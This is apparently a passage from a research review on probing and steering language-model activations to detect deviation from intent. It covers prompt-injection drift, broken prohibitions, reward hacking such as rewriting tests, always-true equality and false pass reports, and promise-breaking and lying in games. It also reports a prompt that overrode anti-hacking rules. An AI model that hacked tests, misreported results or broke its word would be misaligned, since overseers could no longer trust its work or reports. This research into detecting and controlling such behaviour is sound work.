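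The transfer results are mostly negative. A general probe trained on all nine tasks did worse than most of the specialists. Its mean accuracy was 0.72 for Llama, 0.68 for Gemma and 0.63 for Qwen, though these averages include layers and positions where no probe does well. Specialist probes transferred mainly to related tasks. For example, Llama's topic probe was 78% to 87% accurate on sentiment and on avoiding a word. When the researchers removed from the activations everything the general probe relied on, the accuracy of most specialists barely fell.

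Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that there is no universal mechanism for checking constraints. Their evidence counts against a single dominant signal, but like other failed transfers, it doesn't rule out a weaker shared one.

### Following a stated norm, whether it is true or false

The most informative transfer result comes from social customs. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. Some prompts state the documented custom, that people don't open gifts immediately, and others state the opposite. When the prompt named the country and stated the opposite of the documented custom, advice from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B matched the documented custom only 17.6%, 16.2% and 42.9% of the time, respectively.

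The researchers trained probes on the activation just before the answer to predict whether the model would follow the stated norm. The same advice, to open the present right away, follows either the true norm or the contradictory one and departs from the other. If a probe had instead learned to predict correct advice, it would rank examples backwards when moved from true norms to contradictory ones, and its AUROC would fall below 0.5.

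| Probe and transfer | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activations:** same kind of norm, different prompt | 0.807 | 0.834 | 0.926 |
| **Activations:** true to contradictory | 0.742 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| **Activations:** contradictory to true | 0.695 | 0.716 | 0.909 |
| **Words of the prompt:** same kind of norm, different prompt | 0.637 | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| **Words of the prompt:** true to contradictory | 0.475 | 0.493 | 0.454 |
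| **Words of the prompt:** contradictory to true | 0.457 | 0.487 | 0.420 |

Each figure is the mean of four transfers. The baseline, which used only the words in the prompt, fell below 0.5 in every transfer between the two kinds of norm. The probes on activations stayed well above it. So the models' activations carry information about whether they will go along with what the prompt states, and much of that information is shared by true and contradictory norms.

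However, one failure is not visible in the averages. When the researchers trained a probe on contradictory norms without a country and tested it on true norms with one, the AUROC was 0.57 for Llama and 0.53 for Gemma, compared with 0.89 for Qwen. Llama and Gemma follow the norm in 93% and 94% of answers in that test, so the probe had to find a few unusual departures, and it mostly couldn't. Arif and colleagues claim a single shared signal without qualification only for Qwen. The labels are also slightly noisy, because the researchers count any answer that misses the documented custom as following the contradictory norm, and a second coding found that 4% to 12% of those answers didn't clearly follow it.

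One sparse autoencoder feature in Qwen looks a lot like a representation of departure. Under a contradictory norm, it was active on 89% of the answers that resisted the norm and 37% of those that didn't. Under a true norm, it was active on 65% of the answers that missed the documented custom and 17% of those that matched it. So it tracks departure from the stated norm, whether or not the norm is true. But it barely affects whether the model resists. Switching it off left the rate of resistance at 46.2%, and switching it on raised the rate to 49.5%, which could be chance.

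These results may not be about intent. A stated norm is a claim about the world, and a user who repeats a false one presumably still wants good advice. Correcting the user would then depart from the prompt while giving the user what they wanted. The signal may largely reflect how much authority the model gives the claim. Qwen resisted the contradictory norm in 5% of answers when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, and in 91% when the user added "I am not sure this is right".

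A fine-tuning experiment illustrates the difference between a claim about a norm and a request. The researchers trained the models to resist contradictory norms, then gave them real requests, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on. Llama did what the person asked in 25.6% of answers, down from 74.9% before the training, and Gemma and Qwen got worse by similar amounts. When the training also included examples of real requests, Llama reached 100%. So the models can learn to treat a false claim and an unusual request differently, but training them only to reject the claims didn't teach them this distinction.

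Arif and colleagues also have a neat way of looking for a clash. They record the activation $h$ with the country and the norm both in the prompt, with each alone, and with neither, and compute

$$I = h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{country}} - h_{\text{norm}} + h_{\text{neither}}.$$

If the model stored the country and the norm separately, $I$ would be zero. The researchers found the direction along which $I$ differs between contradictory and true norms, without using the models' answers. This direction predicted resistance with an AUROC of 0.575 for Llama and Gemma and 0.731 for Qwen. It measures a clash between a claim and a country, but the same subtraction would work for a request and an output.

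### Noticing an instruction that the user didn't give

Sometimes an instruction comes from neither the user nor the developer. For example, if a user asks a model to summarise a web page that contains the sentence "ignore your task and write a poem", and the model writes the poem, it has drifted from the user's task.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, tried to detect this from the difference between two activations, one recorded after the model had read the user's task alone and one after it had also read the document:

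$$\Delta = h(\text{task and document}) - h(\text{task}).$$

Linear probes on $\Delta$ reached AUROCs of at least 0.99 on six models. The probes were trained on harmless injected tasks but also worked on jailbreaks and malicious requests. In a harder test, the clean documents contained the same questions as the poisoned ones, but as part of the prose ("you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?"). On a small Phi-3 model, the AUROC was about 0.6 in the early layers tested and at least 0.989 from layer 15 onwards, so the probe was evidently detecting more than the presence of a question.

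The method detects that a document contains something the model treats as an instruction, not that the model has violated the user's instruction. In a related measure, the distance between the two activations was about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected task. Detecting injected instructions is useful for security, but a model that registers the poem request without writing the poem has done what the user wanted.

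*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) includes a good intent flip for such a probe. The sender of an email asks when a company will release its next model. The question is just information if the user wants a summary of new emails, but the model should answer it if the user wants replies to them.

Kariyappa and Suh study written reasoning and behaviour, not activations, but one of their results bears on what activations might contain. They told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English and later asked for a reply in French. With one exchange of unrelated chat in between, the model obeyed the original rule 61.7% of the time. With eight exchanges, it never did. But when they asked it directly, it recognised both the conflict and the rule-breaking reply almost perfectly. The model can evidently work out that a reply breaks the rule, but this experiment doesn't show whether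 it does so when nobody asks. Probes could test that.

### A robot told what not to do

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, studied OpenVLA, which contains a language model and turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, they gave it prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". The robot performed the forbidden task in 95 of 120 attempts (79%) and stalled in the other 25. Its success rate on ordinary instructions was 78%, so the word "not" made no detectable difference.

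Monitors that don't use the instruction rarely detected the forbidden actions. One based on the model's uncertainty about its next movement flagged 21% of them, and a probe for task success flagged 7%. Such monitors check for signs that a robot is about to fail, but this robot was doing the wrong task competently.

The researchers also trained a probe to read the robot's goal. If $p(k)$ is the probability that the probe gives to goal $k$, and $A$ is the set of goals that the instruction allows, the monitor's score is

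$$s = \max_{k \notin A} \log p(k) - \max_{k \in A} \log p(k).$$

The monitor gives a high score when the most likely goal is one the instruction rules out. It flagged all 95 forbidden actions, but also all 25 stalls, in which the robot hadn't done the forbidden task. It was detecting the goal named in the instruction, so a rule that checked for the word "not" would have worked just as well.

The goal probe did better when the researchers changed the instruction partway through a task. The robot followed the new instruction 35% of the time. Among attempts at the same pair of tasks, the goal probe separated ignored changes from followed ones with an AUROC of 0.88, versus 0.74 for the success probe and 0.59 for the uncertainty monitor. But an outside probe that saw only image features and the words of the instruction reached 0.87, so access to the robot's activations added no detectable benefit.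 Most of the ignored changes were also stalls, and the robot completed the wrong task in only 23 of 285 attempts, so both probes were largely detecting that the robot was stuck.

Reading a goal isn't the same as reading a departure from it, because the probe supplies only $p$ in the formula, while the researchers supply $A$ and make the comparison themselves. To represent the departure, OpenVLA would have to combine its goal with what the instruction allows, and under prohibitions it apparently doesn't. A separate probe could detect the word "not" in the activations, perfectly at layer 4 and with 76% balanced accuracy at layer 28. But the goal probe's reading for the named task stayed at 0.73 or above through layer 28, with or without the "not", and the model still pursued the forbidden goal despite having both pieces of information.

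This is one small robot model, and none of the ten instructions in its final training contained a negation. A general-purpose language model has been trained on many prohibitions and may combine the two pieces much better. Still, the distinction applies to any probe that reads a goal. Steering has the same limitation. Srivastava and Aqlan made the robot switch to another task in 12 of 18 attempts by changing activations at the instruction's tokens in layer 8, but that changes which goal the robot pursues, not whether it respects the instruction. A readable goal also doesn't guarantee that the robot will act on it. In another kind of robot model, *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) found no significant link between how well a probe could read an instruction's target and whether the robot carried out the instruction, though with only 15 scenes it could easily have missed one.

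### How broken instructions score on the five tests

| Test | Result for instructions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading within one domain | Passed | Probes separate matching from mismatched responses with 85% to 95% accuracy, though some of this may come from the text alone. |
| Transfer | Mixed | A signal for following norms carries over between true and contradictory ones, most fully in Qwen. Probes do poorly across different types of instruction. |
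| Intent flip | Partly passed | Swapped responses and reversed norms both produce signals that depend on the prompt. But the swapped responses leave room for surprise, and a norm isn't a request. |
| Steering | Weak | Steering can change which party Llama obeys or which task a robot performs. Qwen's feature for departing from a norm hardly affects its answers. |
| Rivals | Mostly open | The words of the prompt don't explain the norm results. Surprise and the authority of a claim remain possible explanations. |

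## Reward hacking: directions that carry over between everyday shortcuts, rigged tests and lies

The Fibonacci stub passes the only test its developer supplied, but the developer wanted more than a passed test. Reward hacks are a purer case of deviation from intent than bugs or broken instructions, because the output satisfies the written requirement.

Much of the research on reward hacking uses a benchmark of programming tasks with corrupted tests. A test file might demand two different answers for the same input, so a program can pass only by cheating. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini identified four ways in which models cheat on these tasks. Some edit the tests, which the instructions forbid. Others redefine equality so that every comparison returns true, count the calls to a function so that the same input can give different answers, or check for the exact test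 input and return the expected output. The last three methods obey the rule against editing tests, and are failures only because the developer wanted a function that matches its description.

Two experiments tested whether a direction for reward hacking carries over to other settings. Wu and Tang took a direction from everyday sentences and tested it on code, and Meek and colleagues took one from code and tested it on everyday text.

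### From everyday shortcuts to rewritten tests

Wu and Tang used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train two small models (Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B) on programming problems. An attempt earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested this. Most of their early rewrites failed because they contained real test cases that the models' solutions couldn't pass. After a period of honest attempts, the models learned to replace the tests with a line that prints a success message. By the end, Phi-4-mini was hacking the tests on 99.9% of new problems and Llama on 78.9%.

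To find out what the models represented while hacking, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of non-coding sentences for each of three concepts: shortcut-taking, deception and evaluation awareness (the belief that somebody is checking the output). They computed each concept's direction as a difference in mean activations, using the last token of each sentence and layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model. All three directions ranked all 20 held-out pairs correctly. Directions recomputed after reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals, so training hardly changed them.

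On code, the shortcut direction had an AUROC of 0.97. Its average score rose with the hacking rate and stayed flat when the models couldn't modify the tests. The deception score rose only a little, and its distributions for hacks and non-hacks overlapped heavily. The score for evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama. A perfect result on held-out sentences therefore seems to be weak evidence that a direction will be useful on code.

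The transfer is impressive because the direction was built without any code, so it can't have been fitted to detect rewritten test functions specifically. But it is unclear which point in the attempt the score is taken from. For the training method that penalises high shortcut scores, Wu and Tang describe reading the activation at the last token of the prompt. That token comes before the response, so its activation can reflect an inclination to hack but not a hack that has already happened.

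The description can't be quite right, though. The method compares each attempt's score $s_i$ with the average $\bar{s}$ for its group,

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\max(\sigma_s,\, 0.1)},$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the spread of the scores, and penalises only attempts with $z_i > 0$. In this type of training, a group normally consists of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt had the same score, $z_i$ would always be zero and the penalty would do nothing. In fact the penalty cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. The likeliest explanation is that the score came from a later token, after the model had started its answer. That would suit a test for deviation, which needs an output to exist. It would also mean that the direction may be responding to the printed success message, which is a feature of the text.

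The 0.97 may also partly reflect the stage of training. Hacks were rare in one stretch of training and dominant later, so if the comparison pools attempts from all stages, any change in the activations during that run would help separate hacks from honest attempts. The flat score in the run without test access rules out a general effect of training, but not one specific to the run with hacking. Comparing hacks with honest attempts at the same problem and stage would settle the question. *HackTrace* (2026), a study of hack detection on about 174,000 coding runs, likewise concludes that evaluations must control for which problem the model is working on. It also recommends labelling attempted hacks rather than successful ones, which matters here because so many of the early rewrites failed.

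### Is a shortcut a violation or just less work?

The sentence pairs are closer to deviation from intent than the word "shortcut" suggests, because both sentences in a pair involve the same measure and differ in whether the speaker respects its purpose. In one pair, a company rewards its staff for closing support tickets. One speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything, while the other reasons that the company counts closures because it wants problems fixed, and so decides to fix them. In another pair, a survey measures satisfaction, and the speaker either primes the participants with positive framing or tries to give them a good experience.

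The shortcut sentences also describe less effort than the honest ones. Closing a ticket is less work than solving the problem behind it, and priming people is less work than pleasing them. The honest sentences also tend to contain words such as "should" and "genuinely". The hacks that the models eventually learned took almost no effort to code, so the high AUROC can't show which of these differences the direction represents. Wu and Tang themselves describe the shortcut concept as capturing low-effort reward-seeking.

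ImpossibleBench could help show whether a direction represents low effort or violated intent. Writing a special number class that compares as equal to everything takes some ingenuity, while reporting that the tests contradict each other takes one sentence. The honest report should therefore score higher than the special class on a direction for low effort, but lower on one for violated intent. Wu and Tang's experiments do not include this comparison.

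The weak result for deception suggests that these small models don't represent rewriting a test mainly as a lie. However, the deception sentences are about hidden agendas and pretended cooperation, which are fairly dramatic forms of deception. A direction built from ordinary false claims might have tracked the hacks better.

### From rigged tests to written answers

Meek and colleagues took 103 ImpossibleBench runs from a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. Another language model labelled sentences in which Qwen was hacking and sentences in which it declined to, for instance by accepting that the tests would fail. For hacking, these labels agreed fairly well with human ones (an F1 score of 0.784).

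For each class $C$ of sentence, hacking or declining, the researchers computed a vector by comparing those sentences with the rest of the same run and averaging over the set $R_C$ of runs that contain such sentences:

$$v_C = \frac{1}{|R_C|}\sum_{r \in R_C}\left[\mu_r(C) - \mu_r(\text{rest})\right].$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the mean activation over the sentences of run $r$. Because each comparison stays inside one run, the vector can't simply encode which problem Qwen was solving. The final direction is the difference between the hack vector and the decline vector after scaling both to length 1,

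$$u = \frac{\hat{v}_h - \hat{v}_d}{\lVert \hat{v}_h - \hat{v}_d \rVert}.$$

The hack and decline vectors overlap (their cosine is 0.35), perhaps because both partly mark a readiness to act. The subtraction removes this common part exactly, because the sum of two vectors of equal length is always perpendicular to their difference. But $u$ is still related to readiness to act. Its cosine with a separate direction for being close to the next action was −0.24, so steering against $u$ makes Qwen slightly more likely to finish and submit, as well as less likely to hack.

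On 30 test tasks, each run twice, Qwen hacked 27% of the time without steering. It had hacked ten of the tasks before, so this isn't its natural rate. Capping the projection on $u$ at 0 lowered the rate to 10%, capping it at −8 lowered it to 3%, and capping it at −12 eliminated hacking. Adding $u$ at a strength of −2 also lowered the rate to 3%, and a strength of −6 eliminated hacking. Under all these settings, Qwen solved between 70% and 77% of the uncorrupted versions of the problems, compared with 75% without steering.

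The researchers then applied the same direction to *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of mostly ordinary writing requests that state how a grader will mark the answer. A model can hack these requests in ways such as repeating a keyword that earns points. The labelling instructions define a hack by what the requester would clearly not want, which is very close to this report's definition of deviation from intent. Activations had a different distribution here, so the researchers used 91 of the 400 examples to choose new thresholds and steering strengths, and tested on the other 309. Steering with $u$ at −24 reduced hacking from 42% to 28% without making the answers less complete.

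This is transfer, since the direction was not changed, but the effect is much weaker than on code, where a quarter of the strength stopped hacking altogether. Other vectors from the coding runs did about as well. Meek and colleagues built one from moments when Qwen cited a list of rules against hacking, and it reduced the rate to 27%. Another, which they trained to promote honest submissions, reduced it to 23%. Their results include no random direction for comparison, so part of the reduction might not be specific to these vectors.

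A steering result also can't go in the transfer table, because the table's entries must come from a detector. It would be useful to know how well $u$ ranks hacked answers above honest ones in ordinary text.

### From rigged tests to lies in stories

Lying resembles test-rigging less than keyword-stuffing does. Meek and colleagues asked Qwen to write short stories in which the protagonist would lose out by answering a question honestly. In one, a man's stereo stops working a week after its warranty ends, and he posts it back to the manufacturer. An agent asks whether it broke in transit, which would entitle him to a free replacement. The researchers generated 20 stories for each of six such scenarios at each steering strength. The share of protagonists who lied, averaged over the scenarios, was as follows.

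| Strength along $u$ | −16 | −8 | 0 | +8 | +16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist lies | 27% | 29% | 33% | 43% | 56% |

Steering towards hacking clearly increased lying. Steering away from it had a much smaller effect, a drop from 33% to 27% that could easily be chance with 120 stories per strength. Meek and colleagues suggest that the base rate of lying may be part of the reason. In three of the scenarios, no more than 20% of protagonists lied without steering, which left little room for improvement. But that doesn't explain the scenario about a job applicant with an inflated résumé, where steering away from hacking at a strength of −16 raised lying from 70% to 90%. In the stereo story, lying increased with steering strength as the researchers had hoped, from 25% at −16 to 45% at 0 and 90% at +16.

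Here, $u$ didn't change whether Qwen did what its user wanted. The user asked for a story, and one with a lying protagonist meets that request as well as one with an honest protagonist. That makes it hard to read this as a link between two kinds of broken expectation, even though the returns agent is entitled to the truth just as the developer is entitled to a working function.

A representation of dishonesty, applied to whichever character is acting, would explain the result more simply. The words the Jacobian lens lists for the hacking end of $u$ also suggest dishonesty, since they include "disguised", "trick" and "sinister". A representation of general badness would explain the result too. The graders recorded only the answer to the planted question, so we don't know whether the steered protagonists also became ruder or more violent. We also don't know whether they made more honest mistakes,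 which a direction for deviation in general might cause.

This is in tension with Wu and Tang's finding that deception tracked hacking poorly. Both results can be true, because they come from different models, and a direction for hacking can contain some dishonesty even if a direction for dishonesty isn't good at detecting hacks. Still, they make it harder to say that either direction represents a single distinct concept.

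### Cheating when a task goes badly

People often cheat when they are failing, and the same may be true of language models. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, built a direction for failing at a task without using any examples of cheating. They had three models write stories about 50 ordinary tasks, such as tuning an old piano or merging two versions of a program, with the work going well in some stories and badly in others. The models had to avoid emotional words and not state outright how the task was going. The direction is the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of story.

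In Qwen3.6-27B, this signal rose before a hack. Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, the projection rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length, while in runs without cheating it rose by 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise separated cheating from non-cheating runs with an AUROC of 0.77. But no fixed level predicted a hack, because 73% of runs without cheating reached the typical hacking level at some point.

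Steering had a large effect on how often Qwen cheated. On one task that it hacked 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of the direction lowered the rate to 39%. A random direction made no difference, and a direction for desperation lowered the rate only to 64%. On another task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Gemma-4-31B also cheated more when the direction was added and less when it was subtracted. For GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction reduced cheating, but adding it did not increase it. The steering was about ten times larger than the natural rise before a hack, so the state probably accounts for only part of ordinary hacking.

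This direction almost certainly doesn't represent deviation from intent. After Qwen rigged the tests, the projection onto it fell from a peak of 6.5% to 0.8%, close to the level for tasks Qwen could solve honestly. The developer still had no working function, so a signal for deviation shouldn't have dropped that far. The direction seems to track whether the task is going well for the model, which would include a successful hack.

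That weakens the argument from steering in general. If a direction about failing tasks can both increase and reduce cheating, then control over cheating doesn't show that a direction represents cheating as a violation. The case is stronger for Meek and colleagues' $u$, because they built it from the contrast between hacking and refusing to hack. But a model that has just decided to hack may well also feel stuck, in the functional sense that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues measured, and nobody has yet compared the two directions in the same model.

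Doubling the moderate steering strength also had an unexpected side effect. Qwen stopped rigging tests entirely, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. Counting only rigged tests would have made the steering look completely successful.

### Predicting cheating without controlling it

Some directions predict cheating well but do little to control it. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen on different mixtures of ordinary examples and reward hacks. They then had each version play a text game about household tasks, with extra options such as choosing an easy grader. The version trained only on hacks had the highest average score on a detector for hack-like activations, but a version trained on a mixture exploited the game far more often. The detector had learned to distinguish hack-trained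 models from ordinary ones, so its score may largely reflect how a model was trained. Steering against the hack direction reduced exploitation for only some of the mixtures.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, describes a sharper split between prediction and control in Gemma-2-2B. It deserves less weight than the other studies because it is one person's work on one small model, and LessWrong rejected it automatically under a rule against text written with language models. The author told Gemma that it had failed seven of its eight attempts at a coding task and faced shutdown. Gemma could solve the task honestly or use a forbidden bypass, such as setting a variable that marks the solution as verified.

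Probes on the prompt predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when they were trained and tested on the same experimental conditions, but only 0.49 to 0.52 on a condition absent from the training data. The probes had learned to recognise the conditions, some of which produced more cheating than others. Other probes were trained on Gemma's responses, and subtracting their directions while Gemma wrote new responses made no consistent difference to how often it cheated. Steering towards calm and confidence raised cheating on one task and lowered it on another. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that calm went with less cheating in Qwen, so mood doesn't seem to have the same effect in every model or task.

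Even a direction that reduces cheating may do so by damaging the model. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, subtracts a "cheating direction" on 103 ImpossibleBench tasks. Cheating fell from 7.8% to 1.0%, but the share of legitimate solutions also fell, from 23.3% to 13.5%. The drop in cheating is hard to measure precisely because there were only about eight cheats to begin with. The drop in legitimate solutions is large enough to suggest that the direction contains some of the model's ability to write working code. When the steering applied only while the model read its input, cheating still fell to 3.8%. The thesis takes this as a sign that the model commits to cheating at that stage. However, everything the model writes depends on how it has read the task, so steering at that stage could reduce cheating even if the model committed to it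 later.

In Wu and Tang's experiment, removing the shortcut direction while the models wrote their attempts lowered Phi-4-mini's hacking rate only from 99.9% to 72.3%. Their training penalty worked much better, but it is weaker evidence that the direction causes hacking, because penalising hacks will discourage them whatever method is used to detect them. A penalty based on a separate language model's verdicts also lowered the rate, to 31.6%.

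### When the user wants the tests special-cased

None of these studies includes the intent flip, in which a model is given the same test-rigging code twice, once for a user who wants a general solution and once for a user who wants a stub.

Meek and colleagues came close to running this test by accident. To see whether a prompt could undo their written rules against hacking, they added a message from the "task owner" stating that the only goal was to make the tests pass, and that any rule to the contrary didn't apply. The message reversed most of the rules' reduction in hacking. Under that message, special-casing the tests is arguably what the user wants, though not what the developer who wrote the rules wants. But the researchers only counted hacks and didn't measure whether the projection on $u$ changed when Qwen had permission. Measuring this would take little extra work, since they already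 have the model and the direction.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also tested a case in which the rules were unclear. Gemma had to complete a business assignment and could open a competitor's finished work, but the instructions didn't make clear whether this was allowed. Steering along the direction for a task going badly had no effect on how often Gemma opened the file. The researchers suggest that the direction matters only when a model knows it is cheating. Steering may also have had no effect because most of the models' cheating here came after at most one rejection, when little had gone wrong yet.

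The best test of whether a model's activations reflect permission comes from work on unauthorised actions, not rigged tests. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) gave four models pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, such as a line in a policy, which decides whether the model may take a certain action. A linear probe on the activations just before the action separated authorised from unauthorised versions of the same action with an AUROC of 0.916, so the signal depends on permission and not just on the action. But monitors that read only the text did slightly better, at about 0.95, because the text includes the fact that decides whether the action is allowed.

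This is still only half of the crossed design, so a probe could pass by adding separate scores for the permission and the action. To rule that out, the experiment would need cases where the user *requires* the action and not taking it is the deviation.

The forum post on Gemma-2-2B studies permission by steering the model with a direction built from 100 pairs of stories about AI agents acting with or without authorisation. The test prompts allowed the bypass, forbade it or left this unclear. On a task where Gemma could falsely report success to a web service, it used the bypass at the following rates (100 responses per cell).

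| Prompt | Steering away from authorisation | No steering | Steering towards authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass authorised | 20% | 65% | 72% |
| Unclear | 59% | 75% | 88% |
| Bypass unauthorised | 31% | 42% | 69% |

Steering away had its largest effect where the prompt gave permission, and steering towards had its largest effect where the prompt refused it. We would expect this pattern if the direction acted as a substitute for permission. On a task with cached answers, the effects were smaller and didn't follow this pattern, and on a task that involved writing to a database there was no effect. Without steering, Gemma used the cached answers about as often with permission (21%) as without it (19%), so permission seems to have hardly affected its behaviour. Only one language model judged these runs, and on a sample of the responses it agreed only moderately with a second model about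 which ones were cheating. These results hint at a direction for "am I allowed to do this?" but aren't good evidence for one, though the idea is promising to test on a larger model.

A proper intent flip test for reward hacking, with the directions read from the code itself, could distinguish between most of the rival explanations because they predict different results.

| If the direction represents... | Stub, general solution wanted | Stub, stub wanted | General solution, stub wanted |
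|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | high | high | low |
| Dishonesty | high | low | low |
| Surprise | high | low | high |
| Deviation from intent | high | low | high |

In the last column, a model writes a full solution for someone who wanted a stub. This deviates from the request without being lazy or dishonest, so a high score there would be evidence against both the laziness and dishonesty explanations. Surprise predicts the same results as deviation in all three columns, so telling them apart would still require a separate check against token probabilities. The evidence from the stories suggests that the hack direction in Qwen is more likely to match the dishonesty row than the deviation row, but this is a guess.

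### How reward hacks score on the five tests

| Test | Result for reward hacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading within one domain | Passed | The shortcut direction separates hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, though the stage of training or the text of the hack may help. |
| Transfer | Partly passed | Directions carry over from everyday sentences to code, and from code to written answers and fictional lies. The effects outside code are smaller and come from steering. |
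| Intent flip | Not tested on rigged tests | A probe for unauthorised actions responds to permission, but it could do so without representing a mismatch. |
| Steering | Passed, with a caveat | Steering changes hacking in several models and lying in one. A direction for tasks that are going badly also controls hacking. |
| Rivals | Mostly open | Verbosity, formality and code style don't explain the shortcut direction. Low effort, dishonesty and general badness remain possible. |

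## Broken promises and lies: where the evidence is thinnest

Suppose an assistant doesn't book a meeting room for Friday. If it told Alice it would and she was counting on the room, it has broken a promise. If she told it on Wednesday not to bother, or if it never promised anything, she has nothing to complain about. Promises therefore let an experimenter change what a person is entitled to expect while keeping the assistant's behavior the same. Unlike a request, a promise creates the expectation through the model's own words, and the person who received it can cancel it with a single sentence.

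### How often models break their word

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models on six standard games from game theory. In one, fishermen share a lake. Each can catch up to five fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three fish per person. The prompt told the model to maximise its payout and listed what it and the other players had publicly announced. The researchers covered every distinct combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five, sampled each model five times per combination, and took the most common action. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Formal agreements don't seem to prevent this, since *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that models also violate contracts when doing so benefits them.

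The 56.6% is hard to interpret as a rate of broken promises, partly because the researchers assigned the announcements to the models, so that every model would face the same choices. Some of the breaches also help everybody. In one example, a model has announced that it will catch two fish, and two other players have announced four each. If all three do as they said, they catch ten fish, one over the limit, and the lake collapses. A model that catches one fish instead has broken its word, but the others would have little reason to object. The models broke their word 72.9% of the time when doing so would raise their own payoff without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would raise their payoff but hurt the group. A probe trained on these labels would therefore learn from many breaches that went against nobody's wishes.

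The researchers also had GPT-5.1 read the models' brief explanations of 20,428 breaches and score how aware of the breach the models seemed, from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic reasoning about it). They conclude that most of the models break promises without expressing awareness of it. But scores of 1 or 2, which mean that the explanation didn't acknowledge any change of course, were a majority for only four of the nine models. They made up 54% of the scores overall, ranging from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano. Some of the data are also odd. In one explanation, Qwen3-30B wrote that catching more fish "would violate my promise" and concluded that zero was best, yet its recorded catch was five.

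A model can represent a breach without mentioning it, hence the researchers' call for probes.

### One probe for broken promises

Only one later study appears to have answered that call. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players could message each other. A random error reversed 10% of their choices, so a player couldn't be sure whether its partner had meant to defect. A version of Gemma instructed to deceive chose to defect in 83% of the rounds where it had promised to cooperate, compared with 1% for a neutral version and 0% for a benevolent one.

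The researchers trained a linear probe on the deceptive version's activations from rounds in which it had promised to cooperate but its final action was to defect. In most of these rounds it had chosen to defect. In the rest it had chosen to cooperate, but the random error reversed its choice. The probe distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 1.00. A classifier given only the messages scored 0.65, and one given facts from the prompt, such as the round number and how often each player had defected, scored 0.76.

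This perfect score is weak evidence, because the probe read the activations at the token where Gemma declares its choice. A model that is about to write "defect" must have information about that choice in its activations, and every defection Gemma chose in the comparison broke a promise. A probe that detected only the choice would therefore also score 1.00. Gemma meant to keep its promise in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds, and in every round it had made a promise from which its partner had not released it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also ran games without messages, so they could apply the same probe to defections there. If those defections scored as high, the probe would be detecting defection rather than broken promises.

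### Why a lie detector can miss a broken promise

Deception probes can't fill this gap, because lying and promise-breaking happen at different times. A promise is a lie if the speaker doesn't mean it when making it, but it is broken only if the speaker later fails to deliver. Someone can promise sincerely and then forget or change their mind, or promise insincerely and deliver anyway.

| | Promise kept | Promise broken |
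|---|---|---|
| **Sincere when made** | neither | breach without a lie |
| **Insincere when made** | lie without a breach | both |

A perfect lie detector would flag the bottom row when the model makes the promise, and a perfect breach detector would flag the right-hand column when the model acts.

How much the two overlap depends heavily on the situation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 write a private plan, make their own public announcement and then act. They measured the share of breaches that the model had planned before its announcement:

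$$\text{PR} = \frac{\text{cases where action} \neq \text{announcement and announcement} \neq \text{plan}}{\text{cases where action} \neq \text{announcement}}.$$

For GPT-5.2, this share was above 90% in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 4.5% in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss for the group. A lie detector that read the announcements could catch nearly all of the model's breaches in the first game but almost none in the second.

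Even these figures depend on the private plan accurately recording what the model intended, and Shi and colleagues warn that it might not. We also can't infer the model's original intention from the fact that it broke its promise. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a guessing game in which a model is supposed to have a number in mind. If the model names its number only at the end, it may have had none in mind until the random choice of the final token settled it. Similarly, a model that breaks a promise may have had no definite plan when it made the promise.

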